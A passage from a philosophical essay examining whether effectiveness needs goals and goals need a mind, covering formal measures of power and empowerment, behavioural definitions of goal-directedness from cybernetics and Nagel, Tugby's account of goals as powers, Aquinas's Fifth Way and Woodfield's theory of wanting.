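Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A reward function R specifies how much reward each state gives, and the agent achieves "the goal R" to the extent that it collects a lot of it. The agent values later rewards less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. The most it can expect to collect from state s is V*(s, γ), which depends on R. The measure, which they write in capitals, averages this over many reward functions:

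POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of such a number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If it can visit the second state but must come straight back, POWER is in between, at about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

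POWER averages how well an agent could do at many possible goals, so it depends on which goals are included and how much someone decides each should count. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward function considered rewards a dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. They also prove that such cases are unusual. In their example, a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer under most distributions of reward functions. POWER is therefore evidence that people can assess an agent's abilities without knowing its actual goal, but not that they can do so without considering any goals.

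### Influence without success

Someone with a lot of influence may still be unable to get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that controls which parts of the environment respond to a person. The person has one of four goals and can take three actions.

The robot can let her operate seven switches but prevent her from reaching any of the four goals she might have. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of events and an empowerment of 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can disable the switches and let her reach whichever goal she has. She can then reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 possible sequences and about 3.7 bits. A robot designed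 to maximise her empowerment would give her the switches and prevent her from reaching her goal.

Even complete control over the relevant outcomes doesn't guarantee success. Suppose an electrician rewires a lift that serves four floors so that each button leads to a different floor, but never the one on its label. The buttons determine the floor as reliably as before, so they still provide 2 bits of information about it and the effectiveness coefficient is still 1. But passengers who trust the labels never reach the floor they want. Their empowerment doesn't change, because they could still reach any floor if they worked out the new wiring. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that swapping which outcomes go with which goals can reduce every chance of success to zero without changing how much information a person's goal provides about what happens.

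Success at many different goals requires influence. The paper's main theorem implies that an agent able to reliably achieve any of N mutually exclusive goals must have at least log₂ N bits of empowerment. That is 2 bits for four goals and zero for one, so a door spring can succeed at its one job even though the door's starting position has no influence on the result.

Influence and success also tend to go together in less contrived cases. The researchers generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was one of the possible goals. They ranked the states in each environment twice, once by empowerment and once by a score based on how achievable the goals were. The average agreement between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Empowerment may therefore be a rough guide to success, but it is a different property.

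### Do these measures refute the claim?

Hoel's coefficient and empowerment both measure influence, or potential influence, rather than effectiveness at a task. The badly wired lift has plenty of influence but takes everyone to the wrong floor, and the door spring succeeds without this kind of influence. Someone who thinks effectiveness doesn't need a goal can correctly point out that the permutation would have a coefficient of 1 even if no one had ever wanted anything, but this doesn't show that the permutation is effective in the ordinary sense.

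Critics can also argue that these measures have a hidden goal, because someone has to choose the states, weights or sensors. These choices act partly as a standard, since they determine which differences count, but they need not reflect a goal. Hoel points out that a thermostat's reading of 20°C depends on the room's temperature and not on the exact arrangement of its particles, since many other arrangements would give the same reading. This is a good reason to group the arrangements by temperature, whether or not anyone cares how warm the room is.

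The coefficient is therefore a better counterexample to the claim that every standard is a goal than to the claim that effectiveness needs a standard. A system can meet the standard "different causes should have different effects" fully, partly or not at all without being directed towards meeting it. How well it does so doesn't depend on a goal, even if, as a defender of the chain might reply, researchers chose this standard with the goal of explaining how systems work. Surveyors also have reasons for measuring mountains, but those reasons don't make a mountain's height depend on a goal.

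The defender's stronger reply is that Hoel's "effectiveness" is a technical term and proves nothing about the ordinary word. If so, to show that something can be effective in the ordinary sense without a goal, we need an example in which it succeeds or fails at a task, not just one in which it makes a difference.

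## Goal-directedness defined by behaviour

The fourth claim in the chain is that a goal is something intended. If that is false, the argument from effectiveness to intellect fails even if every standard of success is a goal. In the 1940s and 1950s, several scientists and philosophers tried to define goals by what a thing does, without mentioning what it wants or thinks. If they succeeded, a torpedo can have a goal in the same sense as a cat, whether or not either intends anything.

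### Torpedoes, cats and clocks

The best-known attempt to define goal-directedness by behaviour is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They proposed studying any object by comparing its inputs with its outputs and ignoring how it works. They used "behaviour" for any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that someone could detect from outside. They then sorted behaviour in four steps, each subdividing the kind named first in the row above.

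| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy for what it does | A running cat is active, and a thrown stone is passive |
| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether the behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal" | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, and a clock is not |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is going on | The torpedo keeps correcting its course, but a snake strikes too fast to correct its aim |
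| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object responds to where the goal is going to be | A cat heads for where the mouse will be, and an amoeba just follows a source |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo does this when it hits a ship. People design clocks with a purpose, but a clock has no such final condition because its hands just keep going round. A gun has no goal either, since its owner can aim it at a target or fire it at random. The torpedo's goal is supposed to lie in how it moves rather than in what its makers want.

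With negative feedback, the gap between the object and its goal controls what the object does, in a way that tends to close the gap. But the object can overcorrect. A machine chasing a light may swing too far to one side, then even further to the other, and miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When one of these patients lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. This purely external description of behaviour led the researchers to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

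The weak point was the phrase "may be interpreted", which they admitted was vague. They defended it by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to take a drink chooses a purpose, and the muscles follow without separate orders. This may be true of people, but it is an odd basis for a definition meant to cover torpedoes, which don't make decisions.

### Plasticity and persistence

To make goal-directedness testable, the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 relied on two features of behaviour. A system has plasticity with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It has persistence if it corrects for disturbances to its course. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) gives the example of a hunting falcon, which heads for its prey from wherever it starts and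 changes course if the prey moves or something gets in the way. An experimenter can guess at the falcon's goal, add an obstacle and see whether the bird still reaches it.

Nagel's version, which he called the system-property view, treats goal-directedness as a property that a system has because of how its parts are organised. As Okasha explains, Nagel wanted one account for people, machines and processes such as a tadpole's development into a frog. He saw no useful sense in which anything in the tadpole's genetic material resembles a desire to become a frog. His standard example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. If someone drinks too much or too little, the kidneys, muscles and skin adjust.

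A thermostat shows how the definition works. Suppose a device heats a room in proportion to how far the room is below the thermostat's setting, and cools it in the same way if it is above. T is the room's temperature in degrees Celsius, Tₒᵤₜ is the temperature outdoors, Tₛₑₜ is the setting and t is time in hours:

dT/dt = −k(T − Tₒᵤₜ) + g(Tₛₑₜ − T)

The first term is the heat that leaks out, and k measures how leaky the room is. The second is the heat from the device, and g measures how strongly it responds. If k = 0.1, g = 0.9, Tₒᵤₜ = 0 and Tₛₑₜ = 20, the equation simplifies to dT/dt = 18 − T. The room warms up if it is below 18°C, cools down if it is above, and settles at 18°C, where it loses 1.8 degrees an hour through the leak and gains 1.8 from the heater. It can't settle at 20°C, because the heater would give no heat at that temperature and the room would still be losing it.

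To apply Nagel's definition, we choose a state that might be the system's goal, such as a room temperature between 17°C and 19°C. We then look for changes that would take the system out of that state if nothing else changed. If the temperature outdoors fell to −5°C and the heater's output stayed at 1.8 degrees an hour, the room would cool to 13°C. But the output rises to 2.25 degrees an hour, and the room settles at 17.5°C. Since one part of the system compensates for a change elsewhere, the system counts as directed towards the chosen state. This room stays between 17°C and 19°C as long as the temperature outdoors is between −10°C and 10°C. Nagel thought goal-directedness came in degrees, so a system that stayed in its goal state over a wider range of outdoor temperatures would be more strongly goal-directed.

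The biologist Ernst Mayr looked for the goal inside the organism. He held that an evolved program, written mainly in DNA, guides goal-directed processes and encodes their endpoints, and that feedback only makes these processes more precise. Nagel replied that a program also controls the knee-jerk reflex, which has no goal. His main objection was that nobody can observe the program, so people must be judging goals by behaviour. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how we recognise something is a different question from what makes it the thing it is. People recognise gold by its colour and weight, but what makes it gold is the number of protons in its atoms. Likewise, behaviour might be good evidence that something has a goal without being what makes it goal-directed.

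### A marble in syrup

Put a marble on the side of a round bowl full of thick syrup, and it creeps down to the bottom. The syrup is so thick that the marble's speed is proportional to the force on it, and near the bottom that force is proportional to its distance from the lowest point. If x is the marble's position along a ruler and x₀ is the position of the lowest point, then:

dx/dt = −r(x − x₀)

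The constant r depends on the syrup, the marble and the shape of the bowl. If r = 1 and the lowest point is at the 18 cm mark, the equation becomes dx/dt = 18 − x, the same as the room's. The marble also seems to pass both of Nagel's tests. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it returns if someone pushes it away. But few people would say the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom.

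Nagel tried to exclude such cases with a further condition, "orthogonality", which he took from Sommerhoff. It requires the states of a system's parts to be independent of one another at any moment, so that the laws of nature allow any combination of them. Tugby's *Teleology* explains this with Nagel's example of the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the steam supply to an engine. The faster the engine runs, the further the arms spread and the less steam they let through. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the arms. Similarly, if an electrician disconnected the heater from the thermometer, the heater could be on or off in a cold room. But the marble's position and the restoring force on it can't vary independently, because at 3 cm from the lowest point, for example, gravity and the shape of the bowl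 permit only one force.

Okasha calls this requirement "somewhat obscure", and it is hard to apply. Suppose two elastic threads are attached to a bead in a tray of syrup. One pulls it towards the 0 cm mark, and the other, nine times as stiff, pulls it towards the 20 cm mark. The bead settles at 18 cm, and with suitable syrup the two terms of its equation match those in the room's equation. The threads can be detached, as the governor can, and then any position of the bead is compatible with any stretch in the threads. Yet the bead seems no more goal-directed than the marble.

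A defender of Nagel could answer that a thermostat has one part that detects the temperature and another that changes it. A heater still heats the room after someone cuts the wire to the thermometer, whereas an unhooked thread no longer pulls the bead. This difference is real, but nobody could discover it from the room's temperature alone. Some of Nagel's allies required negative feedback instead, but that also excludes the marble only if feedback needs something like a sensor. If feedback only requires that the distance from an endpoint controls the movement back, the marble qualifies. Both conditions save the definition by adding requirements about the system's internal workings, so it no longer defines goal-directedness by behaviour alone.

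Requiring a constant supply of energy doesn't help much either. It would exclude the marble, which needs no energy at rest, and keep the heated room, which always needs it. But it would also keep a leaky bucket under a running tap, and most people wouldn't say a bucket has a goal. The bucket depends on a constant supply too. Its water settles at the depth where it leaks out as fast as it comes in, and returns to that depth if someone scoops some out.

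The alternative is to count the marble as goal-directed. Tugby points out that if goal-directedness comes in degrees, a marble could have very little of it. Since 2012, the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea has developed an account of this kind based on persistence and plasticity. He suggests that a goal-directed thing is usually guided by something larger that surrounds it. For example, a bacterium swims up a food gradient that extends far beyond its body. If a current knocks the bacterium aside, it is still in the gradient and can use it to get back on course, which explains its persistence. It can also start from many places in the gradient, which explains its plasticity. The bowl guides the marble in a similar way, but only over a few centimetres and against very few kinds of disturbance.

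Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gives a similar definition. An "optimizing system" is a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much broader set, called the basin, despite disturbances along the way. Flint treats the system as a whole and doesn't look for a separate agent or mind that does the optimizing. The door spring, which scores zero on Hoel's coefficient, fits this definition well because the door ends up shut wherever it starts.

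The definition leaves open how small the target has to be compared with the basin. Living things reliably end up dead despite many disturbances, but there are so many ways of being dead that death may be too large a target to count. The clause about disturbances also adds less than it seems to, because a system knocked to another point in the basin is in the same position as one that started there. The marble also meets the definition easily. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization" and notes that most definitions include them, although people are interested in optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. How surprising a process is depends partly on who is watching it.

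### Taylor's criticism

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. He also took "correlation" in its ordinary sense, as a mutual relationship between two things. In that sense, a clockwork car that runs into a skirting board has reached a goal, since it supplies its own energy and ends up touching something. Taylor suspected that anyone who picks out one outcome as a machine's goal is tacitly relying on human purposes.

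Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he objected to almost everything in their paper. His point about still objects is weak. The 1943 paper had already conceded that "behaviour" was too broad a term to be useful without further divisions, and the first division excludes still objects because they supply no energy. The clockwork car is a better counterexample, but experiments can distinguish it from a torpedo. If someone moves the car or puts a cushion in its way, it doesn't correct its course to reach the skirting board, whereas a torpedo changes course when the ship turns.

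Rosenblueth and Wiener could answer the charge about human purposes by saying that a machine's goal may differ from its designer's. They mentioned a weapon that turns out to pursue victims its designer never meant it to harm. Knowing the designer's intentions would be little help in escaping it. The example is a good reason to think that machines can be directed towards outcomes nobody intended, but it doesn't show that their behaviour singles out one outcome as the goal. Identifying a single goal from behaviour became the main difficulty for every later version of the behavioural definition.

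### Goals that are never reached

We would normally say that a missile that chases a decoy and falls into the sea was still trying to hit an aircraft. Accounts that define goal-directedness by plasticity and persistence have trouble with this case, because both concern how a system reaches its goal, and the missile never reached its goal. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts theories of "trial and success" because they make no provision for failure.

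One reply is to look at other systems of the same kind. Most missiles of that design hit aircraft when there are no decoys, so it is reasonable to say that this one was pursuing an aircraft. The reply doesn't help when no system of that kind ever succeeds. The room with the thermostat set to 20°C, for example, settles at 18°C when it is 0°C outdoors, and never reaches 20°C while it is colder than that outdoors. Nor can we work out the setting from the room's temperature record in steady weather. A leakier room with a weaker heater, where k and g are both 0.5, also obeys dT/dt = 18 − T when its thermostat is set to 36°C and it is 0°C outdoors. The two rooms behave differently only when the weather changes. At −10°C outdoors, the first settles at 17°C and the second at 13°C. We can therefore distinguish systems that look identical in one condition by observing them in others.

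Sometimes a system pursues something that doesn't exist. A salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up, and chemists have searched for elements that turned out not to exist. Such cases are especially awkward for anyone who defines goals by negative feedback, because Rosenblueth and colleagues held that some signals must come from the goal, and none can come from something that doesn't exist.

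Frederick Adams, a philosopher who defended the feedback account in 1979, replied that the signals can come from an inner representation of the target, such as the position of a thermostat's dial, rather than from the target itself. A salmon that remembers the smell of its stream still has the memory after the stream has gone. The proposal also explains why we would say the thermostat is aiming at 20°C and falling short. But it depends on what is inside the system, and Tugby doubts that a device as simple as a thermostat literally represents anything.

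### The cat at the mousehole

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse comes out. Most people would say the cat is trying to catch a mouse, but crouching is also consistent with its being after a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who has probably cried at night while both parents were fast asleep. It is hard to say what in the behaviour alone would make milk the goal of the crying rather than play or a cuddle.

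A defender could reply that a goal must be something the behaviour makes more likely. Crouching by a hole improves a cat's chances of catching a mouse, but not of catching a passing bird. Experiments can narrow the options further. If the cat leaves when someone blocks the hole, it was probably waiting for something to come out. If it still hunts right after a large dinner, it probably isn't hunting for food.

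These tests are useful, and researchers who study animal behaviour use similar ones, but they still leave several possible goals. The cat may want to catch a mouse, to catch any small animal that comes out, or just to have something to chase, and crouching by the hole helps with all of these. An experimenter who sends out a vole can learn whether the cat would chase it, but not whether the cat had been waiting for a vole, since an animal can take an opportunity it wasn't looking for.

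### What the cat would have done

The natural repair is to define goals by what a system would do instead of what it has done. On this proposal, the cat's goal is to catch a mouse if the cat would catch one that came out of the hole, persisting if necessary. The cat can therefore have this goal even if no mouse ever comes out. Nagel sometimes wrote this way himself, as when he described how the kidneys would have responded to more water in the blood.

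Tugby compares this with attempts to define dispositions, such as being fragile or soluble. A simple definition says that a thing is fragile if it would break if struck. Definitions of this form ran into three kinds of counterexample in the 1990s. Tugby finds that critics of Nagel and Braithwaite had already raised very similar ones about goals.

| Counterexample | For a disposition | For a goal |
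|---|---|---|
| Fink: the test itself removes the property | A wire is live, but a device cuts the power the instant anything touches it | The cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would distract it with salmon as soon as one appeared |
| Antidote: something outside prevents the result | A pile of uranium is disposed to start a chain reaction, but boron rods absorb the radiation | A bird of prey is trying to kill, but strange shadows throw off its aim and it only ever wounds |
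| Mimicker: the result occurs without the property | A polystyrene dish isn't fragile, but the noise it makes when struck annoys someone into tearing it apart | The cat is waiting for a mouse, but it would also go after a bowl of cream |

The philosopher David Lewis's answer to finks would require the cat to keep the relevant inner properties long enough to finish the hunt. This solves the salmon case, because the salmon changes the cat's state of mind, but not the shadow case, because the shadows don't change the bird's inner properties.

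Another option is to say that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles. Tugby argues that this condition is either impossible to spell out or empty. Nobody could list every circumstance that might save the mouse. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents the catch, the definition amounts to "the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it", which is as true of a cushion as of a cat. Adding "provided that its goal doesn't change" makes the definition circular. Scheffler also imagined a dog pawing at the door of a cave, and Nissen objected that if someone opened the door, the dog might feel the bitter cold outside and stay where it is. We could exclude that case as a change of goal only if we already knew what a goal is.

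Tugby doesn't claim to have shown that every such definition must fail. One of the more promising proposals about dispositions requires the result only in a suitable proportion of cases, and something similar might work for goals. A biologist could reasonably say that a rule with a few exotic exceptions is good enough for studying falcons.

A harder problem arises when someone holds a candle next to a thermostat's sensor, so that the heater shuts off and the room gets cold. The thermostat's goal may be to keep the sensor at a certain temperature, in which case it is succeeding, or to keep the room at a certain temperature, in which case the candle has made it fail. Both descriptions fit everything the thermostat does and everything it would do in other conditions. They differ only in which conditions count as interference, and a longer list of what the thermostat would do cannot settle that.

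### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby responds to the counterexamples by reversing the order of explanation. On his account, the cat would chase a mouse because it has the goal, not the other way round. He suggests that goal-directedness is a "power", a real property that is directed towards a certain result whether or not the result ever occurs. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water, and many philosophers now think that its solubility can't be reduced to any set of statements about what it would do. A goal-directed power would be one that a complex system can exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles. Plasticity and persistence would still describe such powers and be evidence for them.

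This explains how something can have a goal and fail to reach it. The missile that chased a decoy still had the power to home in on aircraft, just as sugar in a dry cupboard still has the power to dissolve. The theory doesn't require a mind. In *Teleology*, Tugby denies that powers are literally a kind of mental or quasi-mental aboutness, partly because a power tends to produce its result, while a belief can be about something without tending to bring it about.

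He acknowledges an unsolved problem with impossible goals. Someone may spend years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which mathematicians have proved impossible. It is hard to see how anyone could have a power to do what cannot be done. The marble example is also still a problem, because if a little plasticity and persistence are enough, most or all powers may count as goal-directed.

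The theory is more persuasive about why a system can have a goal it fails to reach than about which goal it has. Someone who believes in powers can say there is a fact about whether the thermostat's power is directed towards the temperature of the room or of the sensor. But an irreducible power isn't made up of anything more basic that we could examine to find out, so we still have only the thermostat's behaviour to go on, and it fits both answers.

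Behaviour alone does not seem to determine which goal a system has. An intention might determine it, or a biological norm that makes some results successes and others failures, or the purposes of whoever is describing the system. If nothing does, there is no fact about whether the thermostat's goal was to control the temperature of the room or only that of its own sensor.

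## The argument that a goal needs a mind

There are two well-known arguments that nothing could have a goal without a mind. One comes from Aquinas, who thought that plants and even falling stones have ends, and that some intelligence must direct them toward those ends. The other is modern and starts from the fact that a goal is usually in the future, so it can't yet cause anything. If either succeeds, the fourth claim in the chain, that a goal is something intended, is true or close to it.

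### The Fifth Way

Aquinas gave his argument in a few lines of *Summa Theologiae*, as the last of five arguments for God's existence. Most of it is about goals, and readers can judge that part without deciding whether God exists. Weigel (2024), in *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way*, sets out the premises, which come down to this:

1. Some natural bodies that lack intelligence act for an end. They always or usually act in the same way, and so as to obtain what is best, so they don't reach their ends by chance.
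2. Whatever lacks intelligence tends towards an end only if something with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
3. Therefore something intelligent directs these bodies to their ends.

Aquinas also concluded that a single being directs all of nature. Weigel points out that this needs a further argument, since every arrow could have an archer without all of them having the same one. That gap doesn't affect the chain of argument here, which requires only that there be an intellect somewhere.

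The first premise plainly covers spiders that weave webs and plants that grow leaves to shade their fruit. Weigel argues that Aquinas also meant it to cover lifeless things, because he held elsewhere that everything that acts intends an end, including fire, which rises, and earth, which sinks. Aquinas reasoned that an agent must be set on some particular effect, or it would not do one thing rather than another. An oak produces acorns and never apples, so something about the oak determines what it produces. In *The Fifth Way*, a post on the philosopher's blog, Koons (2022) calls this a "deflationary" understanding of ends, in which a thing acts for an end whenever it exercises its natural powers. By that standard, the marble in syrup has an end too. This makes the premise easy to accept, but "end" no longer means most of what people mean by "goal".

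The regularity of an effect is weak evidence that the effect is a goal, since a regular effect can be neither a coincidence nor a goal. For example, the moon's gravity raises the tides every day, but Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, considers it obviously metaphorical to say that the moon's pull has the purpose of raising them.

Aquinas's other evidence, that natural bodies act for the best, is more demanding, though it doesn't require perfection. As Weigel explains, people aren't the fastest animals, but their limbs are good enough to keep them alive. Aquinas also observed that heat breaks things down, which is helpful only up to a point. He thought that if heat and similar causes were the only ones in nature, useful arrangements would arise only by chance. Natural selection, which he knew nothing about, is an alternative to both chance and planning, since it can preserve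 useful arrangements that nobody planned.

In the following century, the philosopher William of Ockham rejected the first premise. He held that ends explain only voluntary actions, so stones and plants have no ends. Ockham tied goals to minds more closely than Aquinas did, since Aquinas allowed a thing to have an end without having a mind.

### "Designedly" or "by a tendency"

Aquinas wrote that natural bodies reach their ends "ex intentione". The English version that Koons quotes translates this as "designedly", while Weigel translates it as "by a tendency". If plants reach their ends designedly, the first premise already assumes a designer, so anyone who doubts there is one will reject it, and the second premise is unnecessary. If they reach their ends by a tendency, the first premise describes only how plants behave, and the argument depends entirely on the second.

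Aquinas's usage supports Weigel. Later in *Summa Theologiae*, he wrote that no agent moves except "ex intentione finis", from intending an end. He then explained that the will determines the end in rational beings, and a natural inclination determines it in other things. The phrase therefore covers stones as well as people, so "intend" has the loose sense in which even an arrow intends its target.

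On this reading, the claim that a tendency needs an intelligence behind it requires an explanation. Weigel notes that Aquinas states it in the Fifth Way without supporting it. Koons asks what the middle term is, meaning the term that connects the other two in an argument, as "mammals" does in "whales are mammals and mammals breathe air, so whales breathe air." Aquinas needs a similar link between tending towards an end and having an intelligent director. Koons finds no such link in the definition of an end, given how little Aquinas meant by the word.

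The example of an archer shooting an arrow doesn't show that a goal needs a mind. An acorn lying on the ground already tends to become an oak, whereas an arrow lying there isn't heading for any target until an archer shoots it at one.

Kronen and Menssen (2012), in *Hylomorphism and Design*, raise this difficulty before defending Aquinas against it. If growing is part of a plant's nature and is good for the plant, they say, a mind could no more make that so than it could make a valid rule of logic valid. Aquinas answered that the archer's push is foreign to the arrow, whereas creatures receive their natures from God. Kronen and Menssen add that no intelligence has to make roses flowers, but they think an intelligence must join the form and matter of each physical thing, because neither can naturally exist without the other.

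Someone who doesn't accept this theory of form and matter has no reason to accept the conclusion. Even for someone who does, the mind now explains why plants exist, while their nature explains why they have ends. If a plant with the same nature could come into existence without a designer, it would have the same ends, and nobody would have intended them.

### Who set the end?

Koons suggests a middle term from another of Aquinas's works, *Summa contra Gentiles*. The principle is that anything that tends towards a definite end has either set that end for itself or had it set by something else. Intelligence isn't part of this principle, so Koons adds a further argument. If something else set a thing's end, we can ask what set that other thing's own end, and he argues that the series must stop at something that sets its own. In his view, only a mind that grasps the good as good could do that.

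The principle doesn't allow for ends that nothing set. Koons compares it to the principle that everything has a cause or explanation, but a mindless thing can often explain a tendency. An acorn tends to become an oak because it came from an oak. Koons can ask what explains the first oak, but then he needs to show that a series of explanations can neither go back forever nor end in something mindless.

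He also admits that setting one's own end seems impossible at first, since anything a thing does, including setting an end, already serves an end it has. His solution is a first cause that is goodness itself and understands itself as good. Someone who accepts this has a reason to believe in a mind behind nature, but that reason comes from a theory about the first cause of everything, not from what it is to have a goal.

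Aquinas's Fifth Way attributes the mind to the director of a thing with a goal, who must know the end and work out means to it. Even if all its premises were true, the argument would therefore support only the weaker version of the chain, on which the intellect can be someone else's. It would not show that a plant with a goal must be conscious, represent its end or choose its means flexibly.

Aquinas thought inflexible behavior was a sign of nature at work. Koons quotes his remark that natural bodies always act in the same way, while a craftsman judges the form of what he is building and can vary it. Aquinas concluded from the regularity of a spider's behavior both that it has an end and that it has no intellect.

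### Purpose without deliberation

Aquinas took the idea that nature acts for ends from Aristotle, whose account had no counterpart to the archer. In the *Physics*, Aristotle wrote that animals other than humans make things "neither by art nor after inquiry or deliberation", which led people to wonder whether spiders and ants work by intelligence or by some other faculty. Aristotle thought that their work has a purpose either way. He argued that if houses grew naturally, they would form in the same order in which builders construct them. Since builders take each step for the sake of the next, nature should too.

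One objection is that builders, unlike nature, think about what they are doing. Aristotle replied that art, like nature, "does not deliberate". He wrote that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would produce ships by nature. He thought the best illustration of nature was a doctor who treats himself, because the skill and the illness are in the same body.

Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on nature, deliberation, and purposiveness*, calls the reply puzzling because some crafts obviously seem to involve deliberation. A shipbuilder repairing an unfamiliar hull has to stop and think. Aristotle's defenders could say that deliberation only makes up for gaps in a skill. A fluent speller doesn't deliberate about which letter follows the "q" in "queen", but she still writes the word on purpose, and a child who has to think about it isn't acting any more purposefully.

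The example gives good reason to doubt that having a goal requires conscious deliberation. But the speller and the doctor both have minds, and the speller presumably has some representation of the word she wants to write, so neither example shows that something without a mind could have a goal. Aristotle relied on the claim that what happens always or for the most part doesn't happen by chance to extend purposes to spiders and plants, and the tides are as much of a problem for him as for Aquinas.

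The philosopher Thomas Nagel (not Ernest Nagel, of the system-property view) wrote that he wasn't confident that "teleology without intention" makes sense, but didn't see why it doesn't. A critic in Law & Liberty answered that such teleology makes sense only if nature never changes. Aristotle could say that there have always been oaks that produce acorns that grow into oaks, but if species evolve towards something, a bacterium must be directed both towards doing what bacteria do and towards something else. This is a problem only for someone who thinks evolution has a direction, as Thomas Nagel was inclined to, and a biologist can hold that bacteria have goals but evolution doesn't.

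### The argument from time

A woman leaves home at half past five to buy milk at six. She leaves because she already intends to buy it. The purchase itself can't be what makes her leave, because an event at six can't cause one at half past five, and if the shop has closed early, she won't buy any milk at all.

The modern argument generalises from cases like hers. A goal explains the behaviour directed towards it. But the goal lies in the future, if it ever comes about, and the future can't cause the present. Something in the present must therefore stand in for the goal, and only a representation of it can do that. According to Okasha, even Ernest Nagel recognised that the view that ties goals to intentions was attractive because it avoided backward causation, though he rejected it.

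The argument is hard to deny up to its last step, which doesn't follow because a present cause need not be a representation. A stretched spring pulls a door shut through tension that is there from the start. Mayr's evolved program would also be there before the behaviour began. Tugby adds that a knife's function is to cut even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, so a future cut can't give it that function. He suggests that by its function we mean, at least partly, what the knife can do now.

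The argument shows only that a goal-directed thing must have some present state that produces its behaviour, and every physical process has such a state.

A better argument for representation is that it distinguishes goals from mere outcomes. The spring's tension explains why the door moves, but not why being shut would be the door's goal rather than just the position where it stops. As Bauer points out, people can describe any process as "for" its outcome if its starting conditions determine that outcome, but nobody accepts all these descriptions as literally true. A theory that requires a representation offers a simple way to separate the true descriptions from the rest. The woman is walking in order to get milk because a representation of getting milk helps to explain her walk, whereas the moon has no representation of the tides. A representation can also pick out an outcome that never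 happens, such as a cat's catching a mouse that doesn't exist.

This is an advantage over defining goals by behaviour, but a rival theory might draw the line equally well. Bauer, who presents the case for representation in order to oppose it, argues that nature contains standards of its own.

The philosopher Fred Dretske, whom Bauer quotes, thought that purposeful action requires thought that controls behaviour. He denied that a plant changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators, because it would change colour whether or not it attracted any. But the student in Bauer's own example, who raises a hand to get the teacher's attention, would also have raised it whether or not the teacher noticed. A more promising difference is that a student who keeps being ignored can try something else, such as calling out. If that is what matters, Dretske's example supports the flexibility reading of "requires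 intellect" as much as the representation reading.

The argument from time, by contrast, could support only the representation reading. Even if something must represent a future goal, it doesn't follow that anyone must be conscious of that goal or able to choose among ways to reach it.

### Wanting, and states like wanting

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield set out a detailed theory of goals as things that agents want in his 1976 book *Teleology*, a title that Tugby later used too. Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) illustrate the theory in a review of the book. If Peter takes an antibiotic in order to cure his flu, he takes it because he wants to cure his flu and believes that an antibiotic will help. The review doesn't mention that antibiotics don't work against flu, which is caused by a virus. Peter can still have the goal of curing his flu when the pill is completely ineffective,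 because his goal depends on what he wants and believes.

Woodfield added conditions to deal with counterexamples. Peter's want and belief must start and sustain a desire to take the antibiotic. Once he also believes the time is right, that desire must lead to an inner state that controls his taking it. Suppose Peter has the antibiotic on his tongue and is still deciding whether to swallow it, but the thought of being cured makes him so nervous that he gulps it down. His want and belief caused him to swallow it, but he didn't swallow it in order to be cured, and the extra conditions explain why.

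Taken strictly, this theory would deny goals to plants, simple animals and machines. Woodfield therefore distinguished a core concept of a goal, which involves wanting, from a broader concept that covers anything produced by inner states similar enough to wants and beliefs. He didn't require a goal to benefit whoever has it. In his example, a calf with a genetic defect has the goal of sucking the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats, though it gains nothing from doing so.

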